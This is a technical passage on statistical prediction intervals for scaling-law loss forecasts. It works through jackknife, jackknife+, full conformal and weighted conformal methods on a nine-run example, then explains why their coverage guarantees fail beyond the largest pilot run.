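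Runs 1, 5 and 9 have the same ordinary residual, but the leave-one-out residual is 2.25 for the middle run and 3.21 for the two end runs. A script that omits the 1/n term from the leverage would give 2.73 for the end runs.

As in the earlier nine-run example, the most extreme values set the 90% intervals. The jackknife interval is therefore ±4.06, and the jackknife+ interval at 10²² extends from −6.14 to +6.95. For other targets, only the weights h₀ᵢ change.

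| Target (FLOPs) | Forecast loss | 90% jackknife interval | 90% jackknife+ interval | Jackknife+ interval as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.00 | ±4.06 | −3.61 to +4.51 | 2.98 to 3.03 |
| 10²² | 2.12 | ±4.06 | −6.14 to +6.95 | 2.09 to 2.16 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.50 | ±4.06 | −8.71 to +9.38 | 1.47 to 1.54 |

At 10¹⁹, in the middle of the pilot runs, the jackknife and jackknife+ intervals have the same width, but the jackknife+ interval is 0.45 higher. Runs 2 and 8 determine its ends. Both runs fell well below the fitted line, so leaving out either one raises the forecast. The jackknife+ interval is 1.6 times as wide as the jackknife interval at 10²² and 2.2 times as wide at 10²⁵.

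### Why only one of the intervals widens

The jackknife's width doesn't depend on the target. It comes from nine tests that each predict one pilot run from the other eight. In seven of them, the omitted run lies between others. The other two extrapolate by a single step, one downwards and one upwards, and the upward test predicts a run with only 1.78 times the compute of the next largest. The jackknife uses the same ±4.06 for a target with 100,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run.

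The jackknife+ uses the same nine residuals but adds the movement of the forecast when each run is left out. Run i contributes a lower and an upper value, and the one farther from the full fit's forecast lies at a distance of

|rᵢ|·(1 + |h₀ᵢ|).

The first factor measures how badly a fit to the other runs predicts run i. The second depends on how much the forecast relies on run i. For a target at 10²², the product is 3.21 × 1.91 = 6.14 for run 9. For run 8, which has a larger residual but a smaller weight, it is 4.06 × 1.71 = 6.95. If a run's weight is positive, its far value lies on the opposite side from its residual. Run 9 came out above the line, so it sets the lower end.

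For a straight line, the weights grow in proportion to the target's distance from the middle of the series, but they always add up to 1. They range from −0.69 to +0.91 at 10²², and from −1.49 to +1.71 at 10²⁵, where a random error of 1 in the largest run moves the forecast by 1.71. The small runs have negative weights because a higher loss in a small run makes the line steeper, which lowers the forecast for a large run. For any realistic target beyond the pilot runs, runs 8 and 9 set the two ends of the jackknife+ interval, and each further tenfold increase in compute widens it by 1.67, or about 0.4% of the loss.

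The interval widens steadily but modestly, at a rate that depends on the residuals of two runs. If run 9 had landed almost exactly on the line, it would have contributed almost nothing to the interval despite its large weight. A small residual at a high-leverage run may be luck, but the jackknife+ interval does not account for that.

The hat matrix also makes full conformal prediction practical for a straight line, because the line doesn't have to be refitted for each candidate value of the target's result. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that with least squares, every residual changes linearly with the candidate value, so the ranking of the absolute residuals can change at no more than 2n values. Checking those values is enough to find the exact interval.

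For the nine runs, the full conformal interval at 10¹⁹ is −3.00 to +3.75, slightly narrower than the jackknife+ interval. At 10²² it is −79 to +36, or a loss between 1.77 and 2.31. From about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs on, it is infinitely long, and at 10²⁵ it excludes no value. This happens because full conformal prediction includes the candidate value in the fit, and a point so far from the others has enough leverage to pull the line almost onto itself. Even an absurd candidate then has a smaller residual than at least one of the pilot runs, so the method can't reject it. The jackknife+ avoids this because it never fits the line to the target. With nine exchangeable runs, both methods have the same 90% guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the much wider interval.

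### PRESS, and the price of another coefficient

The residual formula is much older than the jackknife+. *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) traces it to the statistician D. M. Allen, who in the early 1970s proposed judging a regression by its predicted residual sum of squares, or PRESS:

PRESS = Σ rᵢ² = Σ (eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ))².

Statisticians use PRESS, the sum of squared leave-one-out residuals, to choose between formulas. An extra coefficient can never increase the sum of squared ordinary residuals, but it can increase PRESS because it also raises the leverages.

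In the example, the squared ordinary residuals add up to 40 and PRESS is 72.2. Suppose the developer adds a term in (log C)² so that the law can curve. This gives X a third column, but the formula is still linear in its coefficients, so the shortcut stays exact. The sum of the squared ordinary residuals barely falls, to 39.7, while PRESS rises to 112.1, so the straight line is clearly better by this measure.

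Dividing PRESS by n estimates the average squared error on new points, but as *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* warns, it doesn't identify which new points will have larger errors. This is a serious limitation for scaling-law forecasts, because the target run is larger than the pilot runs and errors grow with that difference in scale. The jackknife has the same limitation, even though it uses a quantile instead of an average.

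The curved fit widens the jackknife interval only from ±4.06 to ±5.00, but it widens the jackknife+ interval at 10²² from 13.1 to 42.1. The new jackknife+ interval runs from 30.4 below the new forecast to 11.7 above it, which corresponds to a loss of 2.00 to 2.20. The main reason is run 9, whose leverage rises from 0.38 to 0.66 and whose weight in the forecast rises from 0.91 to 5.07. An error of 1 in that run would move the forecast by about 5. Errors at the pilot runs barely reveal this sensitivity, because a curve can follow all nine points closely and still vary widely at 100 times their compute.

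### Where the shortcut stops

A law with a free irreducible loss E can also curve, but it isn't linear in its coefficients. Estimating E from all nine runs, treating it as known, and applying the shortcut to log(L − E) would understate the uncertainty. A real refit without run 9 would choose a new E, and the jackknife+ is meant to include that change in what it measures. The fixed-exponent method from Bu and colleagues has the same limitation, because the shortcut gives exact residuals for one exponent, but each real refit would choose its own.

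Leverage can be approximated for nonlinear laws. *Systematic biases in low frequency radio interferometric data due to calibration* (2016), a paper on radio telescopes, defines it for nonlinear models by perturbing the data slightly and re-estimating the parameters. Leaving out the largest run is a bigger change than that, so this leverage can usefully warn that a fit is unstable, but it is a poor substitute for refitting.

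The Huber loss causes a different problem. Its usual threshold is 0.001 in the natural log of the model's loss, while even the smallest residual in the example's table, 0.001 in base-10 logs, is 0.0023 in natural logs. With so low a threshold, a Huber fit behaves almost like one that minimises the sum of absolute errors, and its line passes very close to only a few runs. Moving any other run slightly farther from the line doesn't change the fit, so that run has zero leverage. Leaving the run out can still shift the line, because it removes a constant pull, but the formula would imply that it has no effect.

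For smooth losses, a well-known method approximates the fit without run i by taking a single Newton step from the full fit, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) uses it to speed up conformal prediction. The correction is much like the least-squares one, with each run's leverage multiplied by the curvature of the loss at that run. As *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) explains, the step is exact if the function to be minimised is quadratic, so the least-squares shortcut is a special case. For other losses, the step adds its own error, and *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) leaves a general bound on that error to further work. The conformal paper also assumes a convex loss,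 which excludes the Chinchilla fit. A single step from the full fit would not show whether a refit ends in a different local minimum.

The shortcut fails when the formula is chosen by looking at the data, even if every candidate formula is linear. Hatstatt and colleagues had this problem with sparse polynomials, where an algorithm first selects the terms. Leaving out one point can change which terms it selects, and the hat matrix of the final formula doesn't account for that. The same problem arises when a developer uses nine runs to choose between a straight line and a curve, whether by PRESS or by eye. A proper leave-one-out test repeats that choice on each set of eight runs and uses the chosen formula to predict the run left out.

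Several other methods also have an exact shortcut. In ridge regression, the penalty adds a fixed matrix to M. Removing a run still subtracts a single term, so the Sherman–Morrison argument still applies, as Tipton shows, with a smaller leverage in the denominator. The penalty has to stay the same size in every refit. Weighted least squares also works if each run's weight is fixed in advance, for example as a function of its compute. Barber and colleagues add kernel ridge regression, kernel smoothing and smoothing splines. A random forest averages many decision trees fitted to random samples of the data, so averaging only the trees that didn't use a point gives the fit without it. Forests and kernel smoothers are of little use for scaling-law forecasts, however, because they predict from nearby points and don't continue a trend beyond the data.

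When a method has no shortcut, the model can be refitted without each point in turn. With the Chinchilla recipe's 4,500 starting points, nine refits require 40,500 short optimisations, which take very little computation compared with a single pilot run. Computing time matters more when the data are larger and the intervals need constant updating. Jun and Ohn timed kernel ridge regression on a stream of electricity-market data, with jackknife+ intervals based on the latest 250 observations. With the shortcut and an efficient way of updating the matrix inverse, each update took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 seconds when they refitted the model for every left-out point.

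With leave-one-out refitting, the developer doesn't need to hold out a run, whether or not they use the formula. The formula is more useful for planning, before any model is trained. Leverages and forecast weights depend only on the compute of the runs, so the developer can calculate them for a planned series and see how heavily the forecast will rely on the largest one or two runs.

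## Should one leave out a single run or a whole compute level?

Pilot results often come in clusters. A developer may train several model sizes at each compute budget, repeat a run with new random seeds, or record the loss at several checkpoints of one run. Results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the fitted curve because they share training conditions. Repeats of a run with different seeds share a learning rate and model proportions, and checkpoints of one run also share a seed and data order. If the developer leaves out one result, the rest of its cluster stays in the fit and keeps the curve close to the omitted result, so the leave-one-out residual is too small.

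Fu and Zhan (2026) show in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* how similar such runs can be. They fine-tuned 35 text-search models, one for each combination of five model sizes and seven amounts of training data, and fitted a power law to the lowest loss each one reached. The law's root-mean-square error on those 35 models was 0.035. They also trained one of the sizes with five different learning rates at each amount of data, and the standard deviation of the lowest loss across the five runs averaged only 0.008. A rerun would therefore probably reproduce most of a model's distance from the law. If all five reruns had been in the fit, leaving one out would still have kept four nearly identical runs in it.

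### Three copies of every run

In the nine-run example from the previous section, the 90% jackknife+ interval at 10²² FLOPs runs from −6.14 to +6.95 thousandths of a base-10 log unit. Suppose the developer trains three seeds at each compute level and, in the extreme case, all three give the same loss. The 27 runs then produce the same fitted line as the nine and carry no more information.

But each copy has only a third of the original leverage. At the eighth level, a run's leverage falls from 0.261 to 0.087, its leave-one-out residual from 4.06 to 3.29, and its weight in the forecast from 0.71 to 0.24. The jackknife+ interval now runs from −3.82 to +4.06, 40% narrower than before. With more copies, it would shrink toward ±3, the naive interval from in-sample residuals. Real seeds differ a little, so the interval narrows less, but it still narrows as long as the seeds share part of their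 error.

### Leaving out the whole level

The remedy is to leave out all the runs at a level together and predict each of them from the other levels. For a linear fit, this again needs no refitting. Let g be the group of runs left out, e_g the list of their ordinary residuals, and H_gg the part of the hat matrix whose rows and columns belong to the group. Write r_g for the errors of the fit without the group. By the same argument as for a single run, r_g = e_g + H_gg r_g, and hence

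r_g = (I − H_gg)⁻¹e_g.

Without group g, the forecast at the target is f(x₀) − Σ h₀ᵢrᵢ, where the sum is over the runs in g. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses the same closed form to leave out whole layers of a language model from a regression that relates each layer's scaling exponent to its geometry.

When all the runs in a group have the same compute, the formula becomes simpler. If ē is their average residual and h the sum of their leverages, then

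rᵢ = (eᵢ − ē) + ē/(1 − h).

Only the shared part of the error grows, while the scatter between seeds stays the same because it is unrelated to how well other levels predict this one. With three identical copies, h is 0.261 at the eighth level, the residual is 4.06 again, and leaving out whole levels reproduces the original nine-run interval. The inverse doesn't exist if the remaining levels can't determine the law, for example when a straight line is fitted to only two compute levels and one is left out.

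### The number that counts is the number of groups

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends the jackknife+ to grouped data. In its example, a study samples classrooms, then several children in each, and has to predict the test score of a child from a new classroom. The theory assumes that the classrooms, including the new one, are exchangeable, and that the children within each classroom are too. Children are not exchangeable across classrooms, because classmates resemble each other.

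The method leaves out one group at a time. Each run contributes a lower and an upper value, as in the ordinary jackknife+, but with a weight of

1/((K + 1)·N),

where K is the number of groups and N the number of runs in that run's group. The remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) sits at infinity. The upper end of the interval is the point at which the accumulated weight of the upper values reaches 1 − α, and the lower end mirrors it. Lee and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α for a new observation from a new group.

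Every group has the same total weight, however many runs it contains. With K groups, the interval is finite only if K/(K + 1) is at least 1 − α, so a 90% interval (α = 0.1) needs at least nine groups, just as the rank rule needs at least nine separate runs. With only eight compute levels, the interval stays infinite however many seeds are added. With exactly nine groups, the endpoints are the most extreme values from any run, and the counting argument for nine single runs also applies, so the guarantee is again 90% instead of 80%.

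Ignoring the small number of groups can push coverage below the target. Lee and colleagues simulated the hold-out version of their method with ten calibration groups of two observations each and a coverage target of 80%. It covered 85.5% of new observations, while an earlier method that lacks the weight at infinity covered 76.6%. With fifty groups of five, coverage was much closer, at 81.3% and 79.5%.

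In scaling-law data, runs within a group may not be exchangeable, as the condition requires. Runs that differ only in seed are exchangeable, but runs with different model sizes at one budget are not, and neither are early and late checkpoints. A developer can avoid the problem by reducing each level to one run, chosen by a fixed rule. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, kept the lowest-loss run from a sweep over learning rates and seeds for each combination of budget and model size. The target run then has to be the best of an equally thorough sweep. If the developer can train only one model at the target scale, its loss will tend to be higher than the forecast.

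### What researchers leave out

Fu and Zhan tested their law in four ways. Leaving out one model size at a time, with all seven of its runs, gave a mean relative error of 3.28%. Leaving out one amount of data at a time, with all five of its runs, gave 2.77%. They point out that both tests are stricter than leaving out single runs, because the fit includes no runs at the size or amount of data being predicted. In the third test, they fitted the law to the three smallest models on at most 80,000 training examples and predicted the two largest models on 160,000 and 320,000. The mean error on those four runs was 4.45%. The fourth test used the same small-scale fit to predict all 20 runs outside it, with a mean error of 3.14%.

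The large corner has the biggest relative error of the four tests but the smallest absolute error. The root-mean-square error was 0.047 for model sizes, 0.041 for amounts of data and 0.021 for the corner, where all the losses are low. Relative error is the relevant measure for an interval around log loss.

When the target has both a new model size and a new amount of data, leaving out one size doesn't fully imitate the forecast. The fit still includes models trained on the same amount of data as the held-out run, and these may share an error with it if they saw the same examples. Leaving out the run's entire row and column of the grid before predicting it would imitate the forecast more closely. This would remove 11 of the 35 runs from each fit.

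Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, predict the best learning rate and batch size instead of the loss. Their models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their subnetworks (experts) to process each token. They had 1,800 training runs and left out every run at one of four activation ratios (the share of experts in use) or one of six model scales before locating the optimal settings and refitting the law. The predicted learning rate was typically off by a factor of 1.11 when they left out an activation ratio and 1.13 when they left out a scale. For batch size, the factors were 1.17 and 1.22. They acknowledge that so few groups can't settle which formula is best, and that they had only one target outside the fitted range.

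*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) leaves out one of twelve parameter budgets at a time. It also gives each budget the same total weight in the fit, so a budget with many model shapes doesn't dominate the curve.

For each way of grouping these data, the table gives K/(K + 1), the highest coverage that a finite jackknife+ interval could guarantee if the target's group were exchangeable with the others.

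| Study | Results available | Group | Number of groups | Highest finite coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Zhan | 35 | Model size | 5 | 83% |
| Fu and Zhan | 35 | Amount of data | 7 | 88% |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,800 | Activation ratio | 4 | 80% |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,800 | Model scale | 6 | 86% |
| *Predict before you train* | 136 | Compute budget | 10 | 91% |
| *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | 152 | Parameter budget | 12 | 92% |

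Physicists use the same device for a different purpose. Schneider, Tabares and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling framework for parameterized quantum evolutions at criticality*, estimate the exponent κ with which the range of correlations in a simulated quantum state grows with the depth of the circuit that prepares it. They delete one depth at a time, together with all the system sizes simulated at that depth, because those sizes all have the same leverage on the exponent. If κ₋ᵢ is the estimate without depth i, κ̄ the average of these estimates and n the number of depths, the jackknife standard error is

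√((n − 1)/n · Σ(κ₋ᵢ − κ̄)²).

This is a standard error for a parameter, not a prediction interval. For one family of circuits they found κ = 1.03 ± 0.03, and for another 1.48 ± 0.35, so the method exposes fits that depend on one or two depths. But they warn that a small jackknife error doesn't show that the circuits are deep enough for the asymptotic law to hold. For the first estimate, they excluded the deepest circuit because it fell off the trend, possibly for numerical reasons, so deleting other depths could not reveal the deviation. Refits of a neural scaling law can likewise agree closely and all be wrong about a much larger run.

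### Most of the tests are interpolation

Leaving out a whole level removes the held-out run's near-copies from the fit, but most levels still lie between two others. As with single runs, only leaving out the largest level tests extrapolation towards the target, and only by one step. In one test, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) interpolates by fitting a law to training budgets of 128 million and 1.28 billion tokens and predicting the results at 640 million. The root-mean-square error was 0.0031 in explained variance, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve between the two budgets but very little evidence about results at 10 billion tokens.

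Averages over all levels can hide poor predictions at the lowest and highest levels. *How Well Can Your Video Model Remember?* (2026) fits a law that predicts accuracy on long videos from a memory budget with up to 13 levels, and leaves out one level at a time. The share of variance explained fell by a median of only 0.016 compared with the in-sample fit. But in 32 of the 174 tests, mostly at extreme budgets, the law predicted the missing level worse than that level's own average would have.

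Adding levels within the same range makes this worse. Nine levels between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs are a factor of 1.78 apart, but 27 levels are a factor of only 1.19 apart, so the one test of upward extrapolation covers a much shorter step. The rank rule may also discard that test. With 40 levels and α = 0.1, the jackknife+ ignores the three most extreme values at each end of the interval, and these may include the values from both end levels.

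Some studies test extrapolation directly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses single-run leave-one-out errors to choose between formulas, but tests extrapolation across model sizes separately. A law fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters had a root-mean-square error in log loss of 0.048 on the runs in the fit and 0.079 on models 2 to 20 times larger than the 30-million-parameter ones. *Skaling* (2026) holds out corners of its grid in one test and the 112 runs with the most compute in another. On those 112 runs, its preferred law had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of a Chinchilla-type law. The law in *Predict before you train* predicted all five test models to within 1%, although they used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Extrapolation errors are therefore not always large,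 but a developer can't infer them from interpolation errors.

### Larger groups soon become too few

Leaving out several neighbouring levels at once would make the leave-out tests more like the forecast. It also helps if neighbouring levels share an error, as they do when the formula is slightly wrong over part of the range. But nine levels split into groups of two or three make at most four groups, and with four groups a finite interval can have at most 80% coverage.

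Testing a longer extrapolation also makes the fit less precise, because fewer levels remain to fit. To test a tenfold extrapolation on the nine-level series, the developer would have to drop the top four levels and predict the ninth from the first five. Even if the straight line is exactly right, that prediction has a standard error of 2.2σ, where σ is the scatter of a single run. The forecast for a run ten times beyond all nine levels has a standard error of 1.5σ. The test therefore overstates the forecast's random error, and the series allows only one upward test of that length. Methods that calibrate on successively larger runs involve the same trade-off.

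For a fixed number of runs, training one run at each of nine well-spaced levels is therefore usually better than training three seeds at each of three levels. With three levels, a finite interval can have at most 75% coverage. Extra seeds are still useful for measuring the random variation at a level, provided that all seeds at that level are included in the fit or left out together. With nine levels, leaving out more than one level at a time would make a 90% interval infinite.

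## Why does the coverage guarantee fail beyond the largest training run?

The jackknife+ guarantee relies on the target being as likely as any other point to be "strange", meaning that its prediction error is larger than that of nearly every other point when both are left out of the fit. This is no longer guaranteed when a developer picks the target because it will use more compute than any pilot run.

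### The target can't change places with a pilot run

The coverage theorem assumes that the data points are exchangeable, where each point is a pair containing a run's log compute and its result. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives a short proof that exchangeable points must all have the same distribution. Swapping any two points leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so those two points must be distributed alike. Nine pilot runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs and a target at 10²² fail this condition, because the target always uses 10²² FLOPs and no pilot run does.

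Choosing the pilot budgets at random would not make the pilot runs exchangeable with the target if the developer then set the target's budget at a hundred times the largest of them. If the pilot runs and the target were ten exchangeable points, the target would have a one in ten chance of having the most compute, but here it is certain to have the most.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes full conformal prediction as a series of tests. Each test checks whether the n + 1 points could be exchangeable given one candidate value for the target's result, and the prediction set consists of the candidates that pass. A developer who chooses the target for its size knows before training anything that the hypothesis of exchangeability is false for every candidate.

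Dependence between the runs is less of a problem. Kuchibhotla shows that data points stay exchangeable if each combines its own independent randomness with a random factor common to all of them. Ten runs can therefore share a tokeniser and a data set that raise or lower all their losses together without breaking exchangeability. But if the developer changes the data set for the target run alone, exchangeability fails even when the target is no larger than the pilot runs.

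### A planned series is not a random sample

Strictly speaking, the 90% guarantee doesn't cover a target inside the range either. It requires exchangeable runs, but the nine budgets in the example were planned at even spacing, so the runs at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs have different distributions for the reason Kuchibhotla gives.

The coverage guarantee would apply if the nine budgets and the target's budget were independent draws from one distribution, say with log compute uniform between 18 and 20. This is often a reasonable approximation for a target inside the range, since an even grid leaves no wide gaps and should represent the range at least as well as nine random draws would. But the coverage is then an average over target budgets as well as training noise, so it may not hold at the particular budget the developer has in mind.

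The coverage guarantee is an average over possible targets, so it can hold even if the interval always misses the largest run. Suppose a developer lists ten budgets, nine from the pilot series and one at 10²² FLOPs, picks one at random as the target, and trains models at the other nine. The random choice makes the ten points exchangeable, so the jackknife+ interval covers the target with probability at least 90%. But it could still miss every time 10²² is picked, as long as it always covers the other nine. The guarantee would then be of no use to someone who only cares about the largest run.

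Statisticians call average coverage marginal coverage, and coverage at a given input conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% prediction intervals are wrong for every patient under 25. The intervals can still have 95% marginal coverage if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

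### How much coverage can be lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a version of the jackknife+ guarantee that doesn't assume exchangeability and subtracts a penalty instead. The penalty uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

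The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a single observation always reveals which of them produced it. For two normal distributions with the same variance and means one standard deviation apart, it is 0.38.

Their method, the nonexchangeable jackknife+, gives each pilot run a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developer must fix in advance. Dividing by the total gives

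w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

and the remaining weight, 1/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), goes to infinity. As in the method for grouped runs, the accumulated weight of the upper and lower values determines the ends of the interval. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary jackknife+.

Let Z be the list of all n + 1 data points, the target last, and let Zⁱ be the same list with the target and run i swapped. Let R(Z) be the table of errors from the original proof, in which a law fitted without points i and j predicts both of them. The theorem is

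coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − Σ w̃ᵢ·d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping data points doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the usual 1 − 2α. The bound requires no assumption about the data, but the penalty may be so large that the bound is useless.

A cruder version replaces the tables of errors by the data themselves, with d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) in the penalty. This distance is at least as large, because a table calculated from the data can't reveal more than the data do. For the pilot series it is easy to work out. The event "the last point has the most compute" has probability 1 before the swap and 0 after it, so each of the nine distances is 1. With equal weights, each w̃ᵢ is 1/10. For α = 0.1 the bound is therefore

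1 − 0.2 − 9 × 0.1 = −0.1.

Coverage can't be negative, so a negative lower bound guarantees nothing. The sharper count for nine runs replaces 0.2 with 0.1, which only raises the bound to zero.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the weights sum to W and all distances equal 1, the penalty is W/(W + 1). This is also the pilot runs' share of the total weight, which must be at least 1 − α for the interval to be finite. The coverage bound for a finite interval is therefore at most 1 − 2α − (1 − α) = −α. Setting all the weights to zero removes the penalty, but then all the weight is at infinity and the interval is the whole line. With nine runs and α = 0.1, the interval is infinite if the developer lowers any weight below 1.

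The bound is more useful when the data are plentiful and change gradually. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time, using full conformal prediction with least squares and a target of 90%. Coverage was 85.2% when they kept the observations in time order and 89.9% when they shuffled them at random. Giving recent observations more weight raised the time-ordered coverage to 89.0%. Each new observation in that data follows many others made under similar conditions, but the pilot series has no runs comparable to one at 10²² FLOPs.

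### Errors can be alike when the runs are not

The version with errors can be less pessimistic because it leaves out differences between runs that don't affect the errors. Suppose a developer takes a scaling law from earlier work, keeps it fixed, and uses the pilot runs only to measure its errors, as in the hold-out method. If runs scatter around that law in the same way at every scale, swapping the target's error with a pilot run's error changes nothing, so the distance is zero even though the two runs differ in compute by a factor of 100 or more.

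Barber and colleagues show that least-squares errors can behave similarly when the inputs are random. In their example, for full conformal prediction with jointly normal inputs, the distance is at most

√8·κ·p/√(n + 1 − p),

where p is the number of coefficients and κ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the inputs vary. This can be tiny even where the raw data reveal the swap easily. For p = 2 and n = 9, however, it is at least 2, which is no restriction on a distance that can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 3,200 data points.

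When the compute budgets are planned and the model is a fitted line, the full table of errors again reveals whether two points have been swapped. Least-squares errors satisfy exact equations whose coefficients depend on how much compute each run used, so one can detect the swap by checking which equations hold. Taken literally, the theorem's distance is therefore 1 even if the scaling law is exactly a straight line.

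The proof can use just the win–loss records instead of the whole table, because whether a point is strange depends only on which points beat which. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of these records before and after swapping the target with run i. The target's probability of being strange can exceed run i's by at most dᵢ. Averaging over all n + 1 points bounds the target's probability of being strange by the expected share of strange points plus Σdᵢ/(n + 1). So for equal weights, dᵢ can replace the distance in the theorem.

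This gives a nontrivial bound, at least under favourable assumptions. Suppose the law is exactly a straight line and the runs scatter around it normally with equal variance. If the target were exchangeable with the pilot runs, its residual would be larger than any given run's with probability 50%. At 10²² FLOPs, that probability is between 66% and 69% for each of the nine runs, because the fitted line is less certain there. Swapping the target with a pilot run turns 66% into 34%, so each dᵢ is at least 0.32 and the total penalty is at least 0.31. Even with the sharper count for nine runs, this argument guarantees at most 59% coverage. The true coverage may be higher, since this is only a lower bound.

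A developer can't check any of these distances from the pilot runs, because all of them involve the distribution of the target's error. Training the target would give only one draw from that distribution, and the developer would no longer need the forecast. Barber and colleagues leave open whether one can tell from the data that coverage is likely to hold. The direction of the failure is also unknown in advance, because outcomes could be more or less variable in a larger training run. Barber and colleagues point out that an interval covers too rarely if outcomes become more variable after the data were collected, and too often if they become less variable.

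### Reweighting for a known shift

Statisticians have a more specific remedy for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Extrapolating a scaling law seems at first to fit this description, because the developer expects one law to hold at every scale and only wants to apply it to a larger run.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a shift in much the way pollsters correct for a sample with too few young people, by counting some observations more than others. Let w(x) be the probability density of x among the targets divided by its density among the data. The error at point i gets the weight

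pᵢ = w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x₀)),

and the remaining weight, w(x₀) divided by the same sum, goes to infinity. The interval then uses a weighted quantile of the errors. If the ratio w is correct, coverage is at least 1 − α.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils (aircraft wing sections), each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a random quarter of the data, measured its errors on another quarter, and kept the remaining half for testing. To create a shift, they resampled the test half so that points with certain input values appeared more often. The target coverage was 90%.

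| Test points | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Equal | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Equal | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True density ratio | 90.8% |

Coverage fell by eight percentage points under the shift, and weighting by the true likelihood ratio restored it. Coverage varied more from trial to trial after weighting because fewer observations effectively determine the quantile. This effective number is commonly measured by (Σw(xᵢ))²/Σw(xᵢ)². However, the shifted points were all resampled from the original data, so the experiment changed how often each kind of airfoil appeared but didn't test the regression outside the range of that data.

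*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) extends the idea to the jackknife+. It attaches the weights pᵢ to the values f₋ᵢ(x₀) − Rᵢ and f₋ᵢ(x₀) + Rᵢ and proves coverage of at least 1 − 2α under covariate shift. This needed a new proof because the leave-one-out laws are fit to n − 1 points and the full law to n, and no reweighting removes that difference. The proof shows that the strange points hold at most 2α of the total weight.

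Barber and colleagues' weighted jackknife+ uses fixed weights and allows for any kind of distribution change, known or unknown, but a penalty lowers its guaranteed coverage. JAWS, the other weighted version, has no such penalty, but its guarantee requires that the weights equal the true density ratio and that the scaling law not change.

Prinster and colleagues ran experiments on five data sets with 200 training points each and an artificial shift, using neural networks and random forests as predictors. The weighted jackknife+ had average coverage above 90% in every case, usually with narrower intervals than the jackknife-minmax. The ordinary jackknife+ lost coverage on the shifted airfoil data.

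Weighting requires more runs even for a mild shift within the pilot range. Suppose the nine pilot budgets were drawn at random from the range 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, and the targets come only from its upper half, above 10¹⁹. The ratio is then 2 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Five of the nine runs have a weight, counting the one at 10¹⁹, and each gets 1/6 of the total. The target's own sixth is placed at infinity, and because 1/6 is more than α = 0.1, the 90% interval is infinite. A finite interval needs at least nine runs in the upper half. Prinster and colleagues mention this weakness of both weighted methods, whose intervals become too wide when the target's own share of the weight approaches α.

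### Outside the range every pilot run has weight zero

Both weighted theorems require the target distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution of the data, which means that targets can't fall in any region where the data have probability zero. If the pilot budgets come from between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs and the target is at 10²², the condition fails.

No target falls within the pilot range, so w(xᵢ) is 0 for all nine runs. The formula therefore puts all the weight at infinity, and the interval is the whole real line, which corresponds to every positive value of the loss.

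Assuming a pilot distribution without a sharp upper limit lets the theorem apply, but the 90% interval for a target at 10²² FLOPs is still infinite. Suppose log compute is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 19 among the pilot runs and 22 among the targets, and a standard deviation of 0.65 in each. The pilot values are the mean and standard deviation of the nine budgets. The theorem applies because any budget is now possible in both groups. But the density ratio grows by a factor of about 1.8 million between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs. For a target at 10²², the nine pilot runs together get less than a millionth of the weight, and they would need nine tenths of it for the interval to be finite.

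Calibrating each compute level separately gives the same result. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version of the hold-out method that sets the interval width for each group of inputs using only that group's errors. This method guarantees coverage within every group, but the interval is infinitely wide for a group with no observations.

More pilot runs in the same range wouldn't restore the guarantee. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) distinguish the uncertainty due to having few data from the uncertainty due to using a model outside the domain of its data. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the first. They also warn that a method may not report any increase in uncertainty when the domain changes, since most methods are calibrated only for data like those already seen.

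### No finite interval without an assumption about shape

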